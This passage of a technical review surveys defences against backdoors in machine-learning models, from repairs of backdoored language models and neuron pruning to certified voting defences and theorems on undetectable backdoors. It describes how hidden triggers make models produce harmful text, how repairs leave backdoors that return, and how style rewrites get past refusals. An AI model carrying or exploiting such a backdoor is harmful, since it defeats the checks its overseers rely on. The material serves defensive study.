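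BEEAR performed less well in later comparisons. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) found in *BackFlush* that attacks on three language models still succeeded 30% to 33% of the time after BEEAR was applied. The backdoors made the models produce hate speech, misinformation and other harmful text, so a defender who searched for only one kind of harmful answer could have missed some of them.

### Planting and removing a dummy backdoor

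A defender can also create a backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested whether this also removes an unknown backdoor with the same purpose. They first measured how much different backdoors have in common. If h(x) is the model's activation vector for prompt x and g(x, t) is the same prompt with trigger t, the average change is

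TAC(t) = average of h(g(x, t)) − h(x)

They compared these changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. All the backdoors made models carry out harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles. It was still between 0.6 and 0.8 when one trigger was a fixed word and the other was a style or a sentence structure.

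To check whether similar answers alone could explain the similar activations, the researchers compared two triggers with an ordinary jailbreak string on 16 requests for which all three produced closely matching answers. The two triggers' activations still resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak's. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the backdoors share something beyond their output.

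The repair has two stages, neither of which uses the unknown trigger. The defender first fine-tunes the model to give harmful answers to 200 harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger, the word "BadMagic". In the same stage, the defender trains the model to refuse harmful requests without the dummy trigger, to keep its ordinary safeguards. The defender then trains the model to refuse 200 requests that contain the dummy trigger.

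The table shows the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B after each repair. The triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean writing style and a question beginning with a word such as "how".

| Hidden trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
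| Question structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

The style and question-structure triggers actually test varied wording, and BEEAR did worst on them. It reduced the random string's success rate to 8.1%, but the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. With the dummy backdoor, the three models' scores stayed between 5.19 and 5.44.

The method also worked on Qwen and Mistral models. After the repair, no hidden trigger in these models succeeded more than 3.1% of the time, though Mistral's helpfulness scores fell by about half a point. When Iwahana and colleagues planted all three hidden backdoors in one model, removing a single dummy backdoor cut the success rate of each to about 4% or less. A style or a sentence structure also worked as the dummy trigger.

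These percentages come from only 99 harmful requests and a single run of each experiment. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase, even if the answer was unclear or useless. Results for style triggers may also overstate the backdoor's strength. In a Llama model whose only planted trigger was the random string, rewriting requests in the style of the Bible avoided a refusal 85.9% of the time. Rewriting alone can evidently get past a model's safeguards, and this may explain part of the measured success of the Shakespearean style. The dummy repair still lowered the Shakespearean success rate, which is useful, but some of the improvement may reflect stronger refusals in general.

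The main limitation is that the defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user barely reduced the success of a hidden backdoor for harmful requests. Planting several dummies with different purposes might help, but could reduce the model's usefulness. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains the hidden backdoor to change the activations in a different direction from any likely dummy.

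### Pruning neurons that respond to substitute triggers

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* presents DeCNIP, which searches for strings that behave like the trigger and then weakens the neurons they activate. The search starts with three exclamation marks and replaces one token at a time, looking for a string that makes the model respond to a harmful request as it would to a harmless one. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish and have no visible connection with the real trigger, but on average they work almost as often. For Llama-2-7B, they succeeded 80.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the original triggers.

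The defender then records each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with one of these strings, A_trig, and on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, A_norm. If both values are positive, the method selects the neuron when

A_trig − A_norm > η and (A_trig − A_norm) / A_norm > λ

With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, the method selects a neuron whose activation rises from 2 to 3.5, because it gains 1.5 in absolute terms and 75% in relative terms. It doesn't select one that rises from 8 to 9.5, because the 19% gain is below the 25% threshold set by λ. In some parts of the network, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by more than η. It multiplies the weights of the selected neurons by a small factor instead of deleting them. Factors very close to zero damaged the model's general abilities, while factors above 0.1 left more of the backdoor in place.

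Across five models and four attacks, DeCNIP reduced average attack success from 65.2% to about 3% by changing 0.1% of the neurons. Attack success was still 29.9% after ordinary pruning and 22.6% after fine-tuning on safe answers. The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tests. On a 70-billion-parameter model, attack success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

All four attacks used a fixed word or phrase as the trigger, so the results don't show whether the method works when the trigger is a style, a topic or something computed from each prompt. In those cases, it would rely on a fixed string activating the same neurons as all the varied triggers. The similarity Iwahana and colleagues measured between different types of trigger makes this plausible, but only for backdoors with the same purpose.

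The search also kept a string only if its success rate was above 90% of the original trigger's, a threshold that a real defender couldn't calculate without knowing the trigger. The ToxScreen experiments showed that a search for harmful answers can find ordinary jailbreaks. Pruning the neurons that a jailbreak uses may make the model safer without removing the backdoor.

### Learning and unlearning unrelated data

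Rachapudi and colleagues tried to avoid assuming anything about the attacker's purpose. Their method, BackFlush, first trains the suspect model on general knowledge questions and a separate set of science questions. It then makes the model unlearn the science questions while continuing to train it on the general ones. They found that this also removes existing backdoors, even though the science questions are unrelated to them.

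The obvious way to unlearn is to maximise the loss on the science questions. This worked but damaged the model's language ability. The researchers had more success with a gentler method, which minimises

1 − cos(h, −h₀)

where h₀ is the model's original representation of a science question and h the current one. The value is 2 at the start, when h = h₀, and falls to 0 when the representation points in the opposite direction.

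With this version, attack success fell from 93–99% to below 1% in all three language models. In one model, perplexity on a set of short stories (lower is better) rose from 5.7 to 6.4, whereas maximising the loss raised it to 10.5. Locphylax, an earlier method that also plants and unlearns known triggers, left attack success at 13–27%.

The four types of trigger were typing errors, repeated words, phrases and patterns, and the gentler version reduced each to below 1% when tested separately. The defence therefore has some generality, but none of the triggers was computed from the individual prompt, and the tests did not include the styles and sentence structures that caused trouble for BEEAR.

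It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from unlearning, because both stages include training on clean questions and the comparison doesn't include a model that received only this training. The gentler version also kept the model's watermark while removing the backdoors. A watermark is a secret prompt that produces a known response, which lets a developer prove that a model is theirs, and Rachapudi and colleagues describe it as working in the same way as a backdoor. Keeping the watermark is useful for the developer, but it means that at least one hidden rule can survive the treatment, and an attacker might build a backdoor that resembles a watermark.

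### Checking for alternative triggers

A low attack success rate after repair shows only that the tested trigger no longer works. Abad, Franch and colleagues looked for other inputs that activate the same backdoor. They subtracted the average representation of clean images from that of triggered images and scaled the result to length 1 to get a backdoor direction d. For each clean image, they searched for a small change that increased the probability of the target label and moved the representation along d.

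The table gives results on CIFAR-10 after two repairs. The BAN repair, which accompanies the detector of the same name, fine-tunes the model under neuron noise. About one test image in ten belongs to the target class, so a success rate near 10% means the trigger has stopped working.

| Original backdoor | After attention distillation, original trigger | After attention distillation, alternative triggers | After BAN, original trigger | After BAN, alternative triggers |
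|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 8.9% | 63.4% | 11.7% | 80.9% |
| Blended picture | 7.9% | 79.1% | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Image warping | 10.4% | 68.1% | 8.6% | 82.0% |
| Input-aware | 10.4% | 85.0% | 21.1% | 74.2% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs suppressed the triggers but left the backdoor. They argue that many different pixel patterns lead to the same region of representation space, and that the attacker's trigger is only one of them. Even a trigger unique to one image may therefore lead to the same region as other patterns. Training on the alternative triggers with correct labels didn't solve the problem, because a new search usually found others.

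The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a search that adjusts each image separately can also succeed on a clean model. The researchers checked that the original triggers did not work on clean models, but they don't report searching those models for alternative triggers. That search would show how much of the 63% to 87% success rate comes from ordinary adversarial examples.

Even if the changes follow d, they may not come from a remaining backdoor. The final layer converts a shift along d mainly into a higher score for the target label, so almost any successful push towards that label could have a component along d. A defender who uses this check should run the same search on a clean model of the same design. If the search succeeds less often or needs larger changes on the clean model, that difference is better evidence that part of the backdoor remains.

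### Checking whether the backdoor returns

Retraining can also test whether a repair has removed a backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took repaired image classifiers on which the original trigger hardly worked and briefly fine-tuned them on data containing very few poisoned samples. The backdoor quickly returned in models repaired by several leading methods. This could happen if a company repairs a downloaded model and later updates it with data from the web.

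The researchers explain this by looking at the models between the repaired one and the backdoored one. If θ_r and θ_b are their parameters, the path between them is

θ(s) = (1 − s)θ_r + sθ_b

with s running from 0 to 1. When the attack success rate rises soon after s leaves 0, the repaired model has moved only a short way from the backdoor, and a little poisoned training can bring it back. Their own repair, path-aware minimisation, makes additional updates that push the model further from the backdoored one along this path.

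A model repaired with the attacker's real trigger and correct labels resisted the retraining much better, but Abad, Franch and colleagues still found alternative triggers after this kind of repair. A repair can evidently pass one test and fail the other, because the retraining test measures how easily the model relearns a particular trigger, while their test measures whether any small change can produce the target label.

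Min, Qin and colleagues also showed that an attacker may not need any retraining to reactivate a backdoor. They did so by querying a repaired model to construct a change to its input. Practical repairs are not guaranteed to remove every trigger, so a defender who keeps a repaired model should continue to check its inputs and repeat the tests after each update.

BackFlush tests a model for backdoors without needing the original trigger. Rachapudi and colleagues teach the suspect model and a clean one the same new backdoor and compare their losses in the first few training steps. A model that already contained a backdoor started with a lower loss, and the gap was similar whether it contained one backdoor or nine. The paper uses this test for detection, before any repair, but a defender could repeat it afterwards on disposable copies of both models to see whether the gap has closed. This would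 require a trustworthy clean model, and the experiments don't establish that a closed gap means the old backdoor has gone.

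## What can be proved without assumptions about the trigger

None of the tests or repairs described so far can prove that a model is free of backdoors. A defender who controls training can get a narrower guarantee, called a certificate, that changing up to a stated number of training samples could not have changed the model's answer to a particular input. The guarantee depends only on how many samples were changed, so it holds for any trigger, including one that differs in every sample.

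### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates from a vote:

1. Divide the training data into k separate parts. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part using only the sample's own content, such as the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Run all k models on each new input and return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, return the one with the lower class number.

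A sample that an attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning label has n₁ votes and its closest rival has n₂, the result survives any

ρ = (n₁ − n₂ − b) / 2, rounded down,

added or removed samples. Here b is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose.

Suppose 250 models classify a traffic sign. "Stop" gets 130 votes, "speed limit" gets 60, and other labels share the remaining 60. At worst, an added sample moves one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two. After 34 added samples, "stop" leads 96 to 94, and the 35th ties them at 95. The prediction survives 35 added samples if "stop" wins ties and 34 if it doesn't. Altering an existing sample counts as removing one and adding another, so the certificate covers only 17 altered samples.

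Attackers gain nothing by choosing which parts their samples go to, because the calculation already assumes that every sample changes a different vote. The theorem also applies when the defender's data is already poisoned. If altering up to 17 samples cannot change the result of the vote, and the attacker altered no more than 17, the clean data would have given the same result.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

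The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. The third column is the number of added or removed samples at which the vote is still both correct and certified for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Samples tolerated | Clean accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
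| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

More models allow a larger certificate in principle, but each model has less training data. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain.

Nine images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, far fewer than the 150 that Qi and colleagues used in their attacks. A vote of k models cannot certify more than k/2 changes, so covering 150 added images would take at least 300 models with about 167 images each. Even with 50 models, clean accuracy is only 70.2%, while networks trained on all the data usually exceed 90%. A small certificate still has some value, because *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can sometimes be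 enough to plant a backdoor.

The certificate shows that poisoning did not change an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate protects against a backdoor only if the triggered input would not fool a model trained on clean data. The published figures also come from ordinary test images, and the models' vote on a triggered image may be closer. The defender has to train all the models, so someone who downloads a finished one can't use the method.

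### Tighter certificates

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) improves the bound by using each sample to train several models while keeping the amount of data per model the same.

Suppose a poisoned sample reaches four models, of which two vote for the winner, one for the rival and one for another label. The attacker narrows the gap by two for each vote switched from the winner to the rival, and by one for switching the other label's vote to the rival. The fourth model already votes for the rival, so the attacker gains nothing from it. The attacker can therefore narrow the gap by up to five, compared with eight if all four models had voted for the winner.

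This raised the share of certified images by up to 3.87 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs with no loss of clean accuracy, but the defender has to train several times as many models. Much larger gains from better voting may be impossible. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, both voting methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from limited data.

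*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one poisoned sample can always change a model's vote. Under the old assumption, the outcome of an 8 to 2 vote among ten models withstands only two or three changed labels. If every model needs at least 20 changed labels before its vote changes, the same outcome withstands at least 59.

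On CIFAR-10, the median certificate covered 219 changed labels with 10 models and 173 with 1,000, so dividing the data among more models weakened the guarantee. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than any of the voting ensembles. The certificates cover only changes to labels, so they don't apply to an attacker who adds a trigger to training images. They are exact only for infinitely wide networks, which are a mathematical idealisation.

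*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers changes to the training data and to the new input together. Each model trains on a small random sample of the data with random noise added, and the new input gets noise too. The noise makes a slightly altered dataset hard to distinguish from the original, which limits how far the average prediction can move. Sampling helps because each model trains on few poisoned samples. If 2% of the data is poisoned, a model trained on 100 samples gets two poisoned ones on average.

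In a test on two classes of handwritten digit, more than 45% of predictions were correct and certified when the attacker could poison 2% of the training set without changing labels. An earlier method that added noise without sampling gave no useful certificates when more than 0.5% was poisoned. The triggers can differ between samples, but the defender has to assume a limit on their size, which here was a Euclidean distance of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that allows a single pixel to change from black to white, as in the simplest BadNets trigger, but not a patch of four such pixels. The experiments used 10,000 models for digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

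Other researchers certify ordinary training without a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds how much poisoned samples can affect gradient training, even when the attacker can change a few samples arbitrarily. Mohgaonkar and colleagues find that such bounds can become too loose to be useful after a few training steps. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact answers, but such calculations can take exponential time. An earlier exact method was practical only for a few hundred training samples.

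Certificates are weakest where data is scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that classify the nodes of a network, such as documents linked by citations. When an attacker could change both labels and links, the vote gave almost no usable guarantee against even one change.

Voting can work better in practice than its certificate guarantees. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), 20 language models vote on each token. To make a model bring up a chosen subject, the researchers manipulated 10% of the preference data, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. When the subject was Donald Trump, at the higher of two randomness settings, the attack succeeded 47.0% of the time against a single model and 1.9% of the time against the vote. These results cover only one attack,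 and a stronger one might succeed more often.

### Why detection needs an assumption

A certificate limits the effect of poison without finding it. Detecting poison with no assumption about the attacker is harder. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) give the defender the entire training set and perfect knowledge of how clean data is distributed. The clean and poisoned distributions can also overlap only slightly. Even so, they prove that if the number of possible samples is infinite, then for any detector there is some clean distribution and some attack on which it does no better than guessing.

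If the number of possible samples is finite, reliable detection requires a training set that grows at least with the square root of that number. To see why, suppose clean images are spread evenly over all possible images, and an attacker picks poisoned ones from a secret subset. Every poisoned image could also be a clean one, so only an unusual number of repeats would reveal the attack. There are about 10^1888 possible 28 by 28 greyscale images with 256 brightness levels, so in practice no image would appear twice.

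Real photographs are far from evenly spread over the space of possible images, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific settings. Their theorem shows that a successful detector must depend on some assumption about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues reached the same conclusion from triggers that resemble natural features. The one exception is the case Pan and colleagues described, where poisoned samples never occur in the clean distribution.

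### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Detection is harder still when the attacker trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it obtain whichever decision it wants by slightly changing any application. The bank can run any efficient test, meaning one whose running time is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

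Their first theorem concerns a defender who sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Any classifier has a backdoored version such that, without the backdoor's secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input where the two versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. These are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, and much of internet security depends on them.

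The input that activates this backdoor is different every time. The theorem also guarantees that a defender who has collected many activating inputs still can't make a new one. Copying a change from one input to another therefore can't reliably activate the backdoor, so there is no shared trigger to reconstruct. This exclusivity follows from the cryptographic assumption, whereas the exclusivity of input-aware triggers came from training.

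A second theorem covers a defender who also has the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple types of model, one that learns from random Fourier features (fixed random transformations of the input) and a network with one hidden layer. The company uses the agreed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, assuming that certain problems are hard to solve. For the first type of model, these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points, and they also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to modern convolutional and transformer networks.

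The second theorem concerns the difficulty of finding such a backdoor more than its danger. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the Fourier model, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that are even more effective than the backdoor.

One theorem shows that an attacker can gain a provable advantage by knowing a secret. It applies to deep networks with whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer, and limits on how much later layers can stretch or shrink differences. The attacker knows a secret change they can add to any input, and the network gives the two very different inputs nearly the same output. Without the secret, finding any such pair is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Honest and backdoored networks also have such similar distributions that an observer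 with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. An exhaustive search could find the secret change, but honest networks contain changes like it too, so finding one would not prove that anyone had planted it. Because the same change works on every input, a uniform trigger doesn't guarantee detection either.

These theorems apply to attackers who control training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues cite the spectral signatures method to suggest that an attacker who only poisons data would probably leave detectable traces. The theorems are also about finding a backdoor before the model is used, so a defender might still be able to recognise an activating input when it arrives.

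### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study that question as a game. In their terms, a trigger is one complete input, with no pattern that carries over to others. Both players know the class of functions that the model can come from, and each function labels inputs 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from the class.
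2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give x* a different label from f, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with x*. The defender has a full description of the function and must say which case it is.

The random trigger in step 2 makes defence possible. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could start with a function that was already unusual at that input and "backdoor" it by making it normal. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original.

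The outcome depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. For example, functions that assign 1 to numbers above a threshold and 0 to the rest have VC dimension 1. Moving the threshold can give a single number either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. More flexible classes have higher VC dimensions.

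If d is the VC dimension, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. When d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a billion, dε is one in a million. If the backdoor changes one input in 1,000, dε is 1, and the defender may do no better than guessing.

To reach this bound, the defender draws many small random samples of inputs, labelled by the suspect function. A learning algorithm uses each sample to predict the label of the input under test, and the defender rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, so the chance that it includes one the attacker changed is at most one in five. With that much data, the learning algorithm's own error rate is at most about 5dε, which is where the product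 dε comes from. The defence works because most of the predictions come from data the attacker didn't change, much as in deep partition aggregation.

If ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can choose d inputs for which the class contains every possible labeling. Changing the label of one input gives another function in the class, which looks no stranger than the original.

This result allows the defender unlimited time, and the learning algorithm behind it can take exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, efficient defence is also possible. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can represent any reasonably short computation. The proof makes the cryptographic assumptions that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a program can be rewritten to hide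 how it works without changing what it does.

In the proof, the backdoor changes the output on only one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win because dε is tiny, but an efficient defender can barely do better than guessing. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces networks as opaque as the functions in the proof.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer by asking yes-or-no questions about the input, and each path through the questions ends at a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, about one input in a billion follows a given path of 30 questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a long path in either the clean tree or the backdoored one. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of following a path of 30 or more questions.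 The defender can therefore reject any input that follows an unusually long path, without learning a new tree.

The attacker in this game must be able to backdoor a randomly chosen input. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who choose an input that suits them, as real attackers can.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, let the attacker choose the input but assume that the true labels, which the attacker can't influence, roughly follow a rule from a known family. The suspect model must also be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small labelled sample. Under these assumptions, the defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it.

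The defender never relies on the model's answer to the suspicious input. They ask about other, random inputs and work out the answer from those. Suppose the true rule is linear and the suspicious input is x*. The defender picks two inputs on a straight line with it, x and x', where x is halfway between x* and x'. A linear rule h must satisfy

h(x*) = 2h(x) − h(x')

If the model outputs 70 for x and 90 for x', the answer for x* should be 50, whatever the model outputs for x* itself. An attacker may have corrupted a few of the outputs, so the defender repeats this with many pairs at varying distances and takes the median of the results.

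The defender must choose the pairs so that each point, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input. The model's average accuracy then guarantees that most of its answers are close to correct. Randomised smoothing, a standard defence against adversarial examples, instead evaluates the model on inputs close to x*, and an attacker who controls the model can corrupt that whole neighbourhood.

The paper proves that this kind of removal works for three families of rule:

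- **Nearly linear rules.** The defender gets a safe answer for one input at a time. The number of questions doesn't depend on the number of input variables, n, and the basic method needs no labelled data beyond the accuracy check. However, small errors in the model's answers can grow in proportion to n. If the noise in the true labels isn't malicious, a refined method slows this growth and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.
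- **Nearly polynomial rules.** A similar method works for curves and their higher-dimensional equivalents, but the errors can grow much faster as the degree of the polynomial rises.
- **Fourier-heavy rules.** These apply to strings of bits and combine parity checks, each of which asks whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Every check in the rule must have a substantial weight. The family includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few bits.

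For Fourier-heavy rules, the defender can build a whole clean model. They use the suspect model only to identify which parity checks matter, then estimate the weights from trusted labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same checks, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result. The proof assumes that every input bit string is equally likely.

In all three families, the final answer can still be wrong, because the true labels only roughly follow the rule. The guarantee is that an attacker can't control the answer beyond a small margin. None of these families realistically describes photographs or ordinary language. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on practical models.

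## Judging whether a defence works

The guarantees that researchers can prove rarely cover a model anyone would use, so a claim that a model or dataset is clean normally rests on test results. Someone who has to accept or reject such a claim should ask for seven things:

- The ways in which the triggers varied in the tests. The word "dynamic" alone is not an answer.
- The poison rate, both for the whole training set and for the target class, and the attack success rate before any defence.
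- The amount of clean reference data and its source.
- The false-positive rate and how the tester chose the threshold.
- The effect of the same defence on models with no backdoor.
- The result against an adaptive attack.
- The attack success rate after retraining. For a filter, this means retraining on the samples that remain. For a repair, it means further training on new data.

### Detection rates when poison is rare

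Suppose a filter catches 95% of poisoned samples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a training set of 50,000 images with 150 poisoned ones, it finds about 143 of the poisoned images and misses 7 or 8. It also discards about 2,490 clean images, so only 5.4% of the images it flags are poisoned.

In general, if π is the poison rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the poisoned share of the flagged samples is

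πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With 150 poisoned images, f would have to fall to about 0.29% for half of the flagged images to be poisoned. Finding the target class first also helps. If that class has about 5,000 clean images and the filter examines only that class, it discards about 250 clean images, and 36% of the images it flags are poisoned.

Losing 5% of the clean data may reduce accuracy only slightly, so a defender who only wants to retrain can often accept it. But tracing the attacker would mean looking through more than 2,600 images to find 143 poisoned ones. Activation clustering had the same problem in the Beatrix comparison, where most of the classes it flagged were clean.

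The detection rate doesn't show whether the 7 or 8 remaining poisoned images can sustain a backdoor. In the ablation by Qi and colleagues, the 49 or so varied images that SPECTRE missed were too few to leave a strong backdoor. Other attacks need fewer poisoned images, so the tester has to retrain the model and measure how often the trigger still works.

The same arithmetic applies to whole models. Suppose one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector has the same error rates as the filter. A model that the detector flags has about a 16% chance of containing a backdoor, and one that passes has about a 0.05% chance. The 0.05% figure holds only if the detector catches 95% of the backdoors an attacker might use. Neural Cleanse missed all 60 input-aware models in the BAN paper's tests. If a detector missed every backdoor, a model that passed would still have about a 1% chance of containing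 one.

Small tests also leave the false-positive rate uncertain. A detector that flags none of 20 clean models could still have a false-positive rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it flags none of 60, the upper limit is about 5%.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports detector results in a useful way. It sets each detector's threshold to reject 5% of clean validation samples, then reports the share of clean inputs that the detector blocks and the attack success rate that remains. However, it uses image warping to represent dynamic attacks, so the test doesn't cover exclusive triggers.

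### What researchers have tested

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers, almost all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Researchers considered an adaptive attacker for about 58% of the defences. Only nine papers measured how stealthy the attacks were, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run. Only one of the most-used attacks had a sample-specific trigger, and the newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021.

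The researchers also ran 16 defences themselves, with default settings, on three datasets: the MNIST digits, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They tested the defences against five attacks, which were BadNets, WaNet, Blended (which overlays a faint picture), AdvDoor (which uses one adversarial perturbation for all images) and Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger the review classifies as sample-specific.

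The researchers tested models at poison rates of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took more than 170 days of computing time. None of the five attacks was input-aware, so the study doesn't show how the defences cope with exclusive triggers.

The table gives average results for four of the defences at a 5% poison rate.

| Defence | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Attack success, ImageNet-1K | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K |
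|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention distillation | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 79.6% | 55.0% | 97.7% | 15.5% |
| Meta-Sift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |

Attack success rate has to be judged together with clean accuracy. With I-BAU on ImageNet-1K, the attack success rate was only 4.4%, but the model classified almost nothing correctly. Meta-Sift was the only defence on ImageNet-1K that combined near-zero attack success with high clean accuracy, and it did so at every poison rate.

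Meta-Sift selects a subset of the training data that is probably clean. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), which introduced it, starts from the idea that a model trained only on clean data has a high loss on poisoned samples. The method passes through the dataset twice, which takes minutes, and about 5% of the data can be selected with confidence.

This approach doesn't require the triggers to look alike. It is best suited to poisoned samples with wrong labels, because a clean model will predict a different label whatever the trigger is. In a clean-label attack, the label fits the image, so the loss may not be high.

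The ImageNet-1K result doesn't test this weakness because AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time there even without a defence. The remaining attacks, BadNets, Blended and WaNet, all use wrong labels, and WaNet was also fairly weak, with average success rates between 48% and 68%. On CIFAR-100, where Narcissus did work, Meta-Sift reduced its success but also cut clean accuracy to below 10%. The ImageNet-1K result therefore may not apply to other data or to clean-label attacks.

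The type of trigger mattered more on some datasets than on others. On the digits, attention distillation and PDB, a defence that plants its own protective backdoor, both reduced attack success for BadNets, Blended and WaNet to about 10% to 18%, with clean accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-100, both methods reduced attack success to 1% or less for local or additive triggers. Trap and Replace, which is meant to confine the backdoor to a replaceable part of the network, gave the most usable result against Narcissus, with attack success of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%.

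Defences do not always do worse against harder attacks. The simple BadNets attack had a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100 despite a clustering defence that ran before training. Detectors of backdoored models, however, did better on simple triggers. Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks on several networks but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

The result of a single run can also be misleading. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

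### Sample-specific attacks in BackdoorBench

A shared benchmark makes it easier to compare defences under the same conditions. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the largest for image classifiers, includes 20 attacks and 32 defences. It gives results for 11,492 attack-defence pairs across four datasets and four networks, with poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. The journal version (Wu and colleagues, August 2025) has the same totals.

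BackdoorBench classifies six of the 20 attacks as sample-specific. Only one of the six, the invisible attack by Li and colleagues, works by poisoning data alone. The six also include image warping, whose trigger works on any image. A defence that does well on "sample-specific" attacks may therefore have been tested only on triggers of that kind, and a reader has to check the results for each attack to find out.

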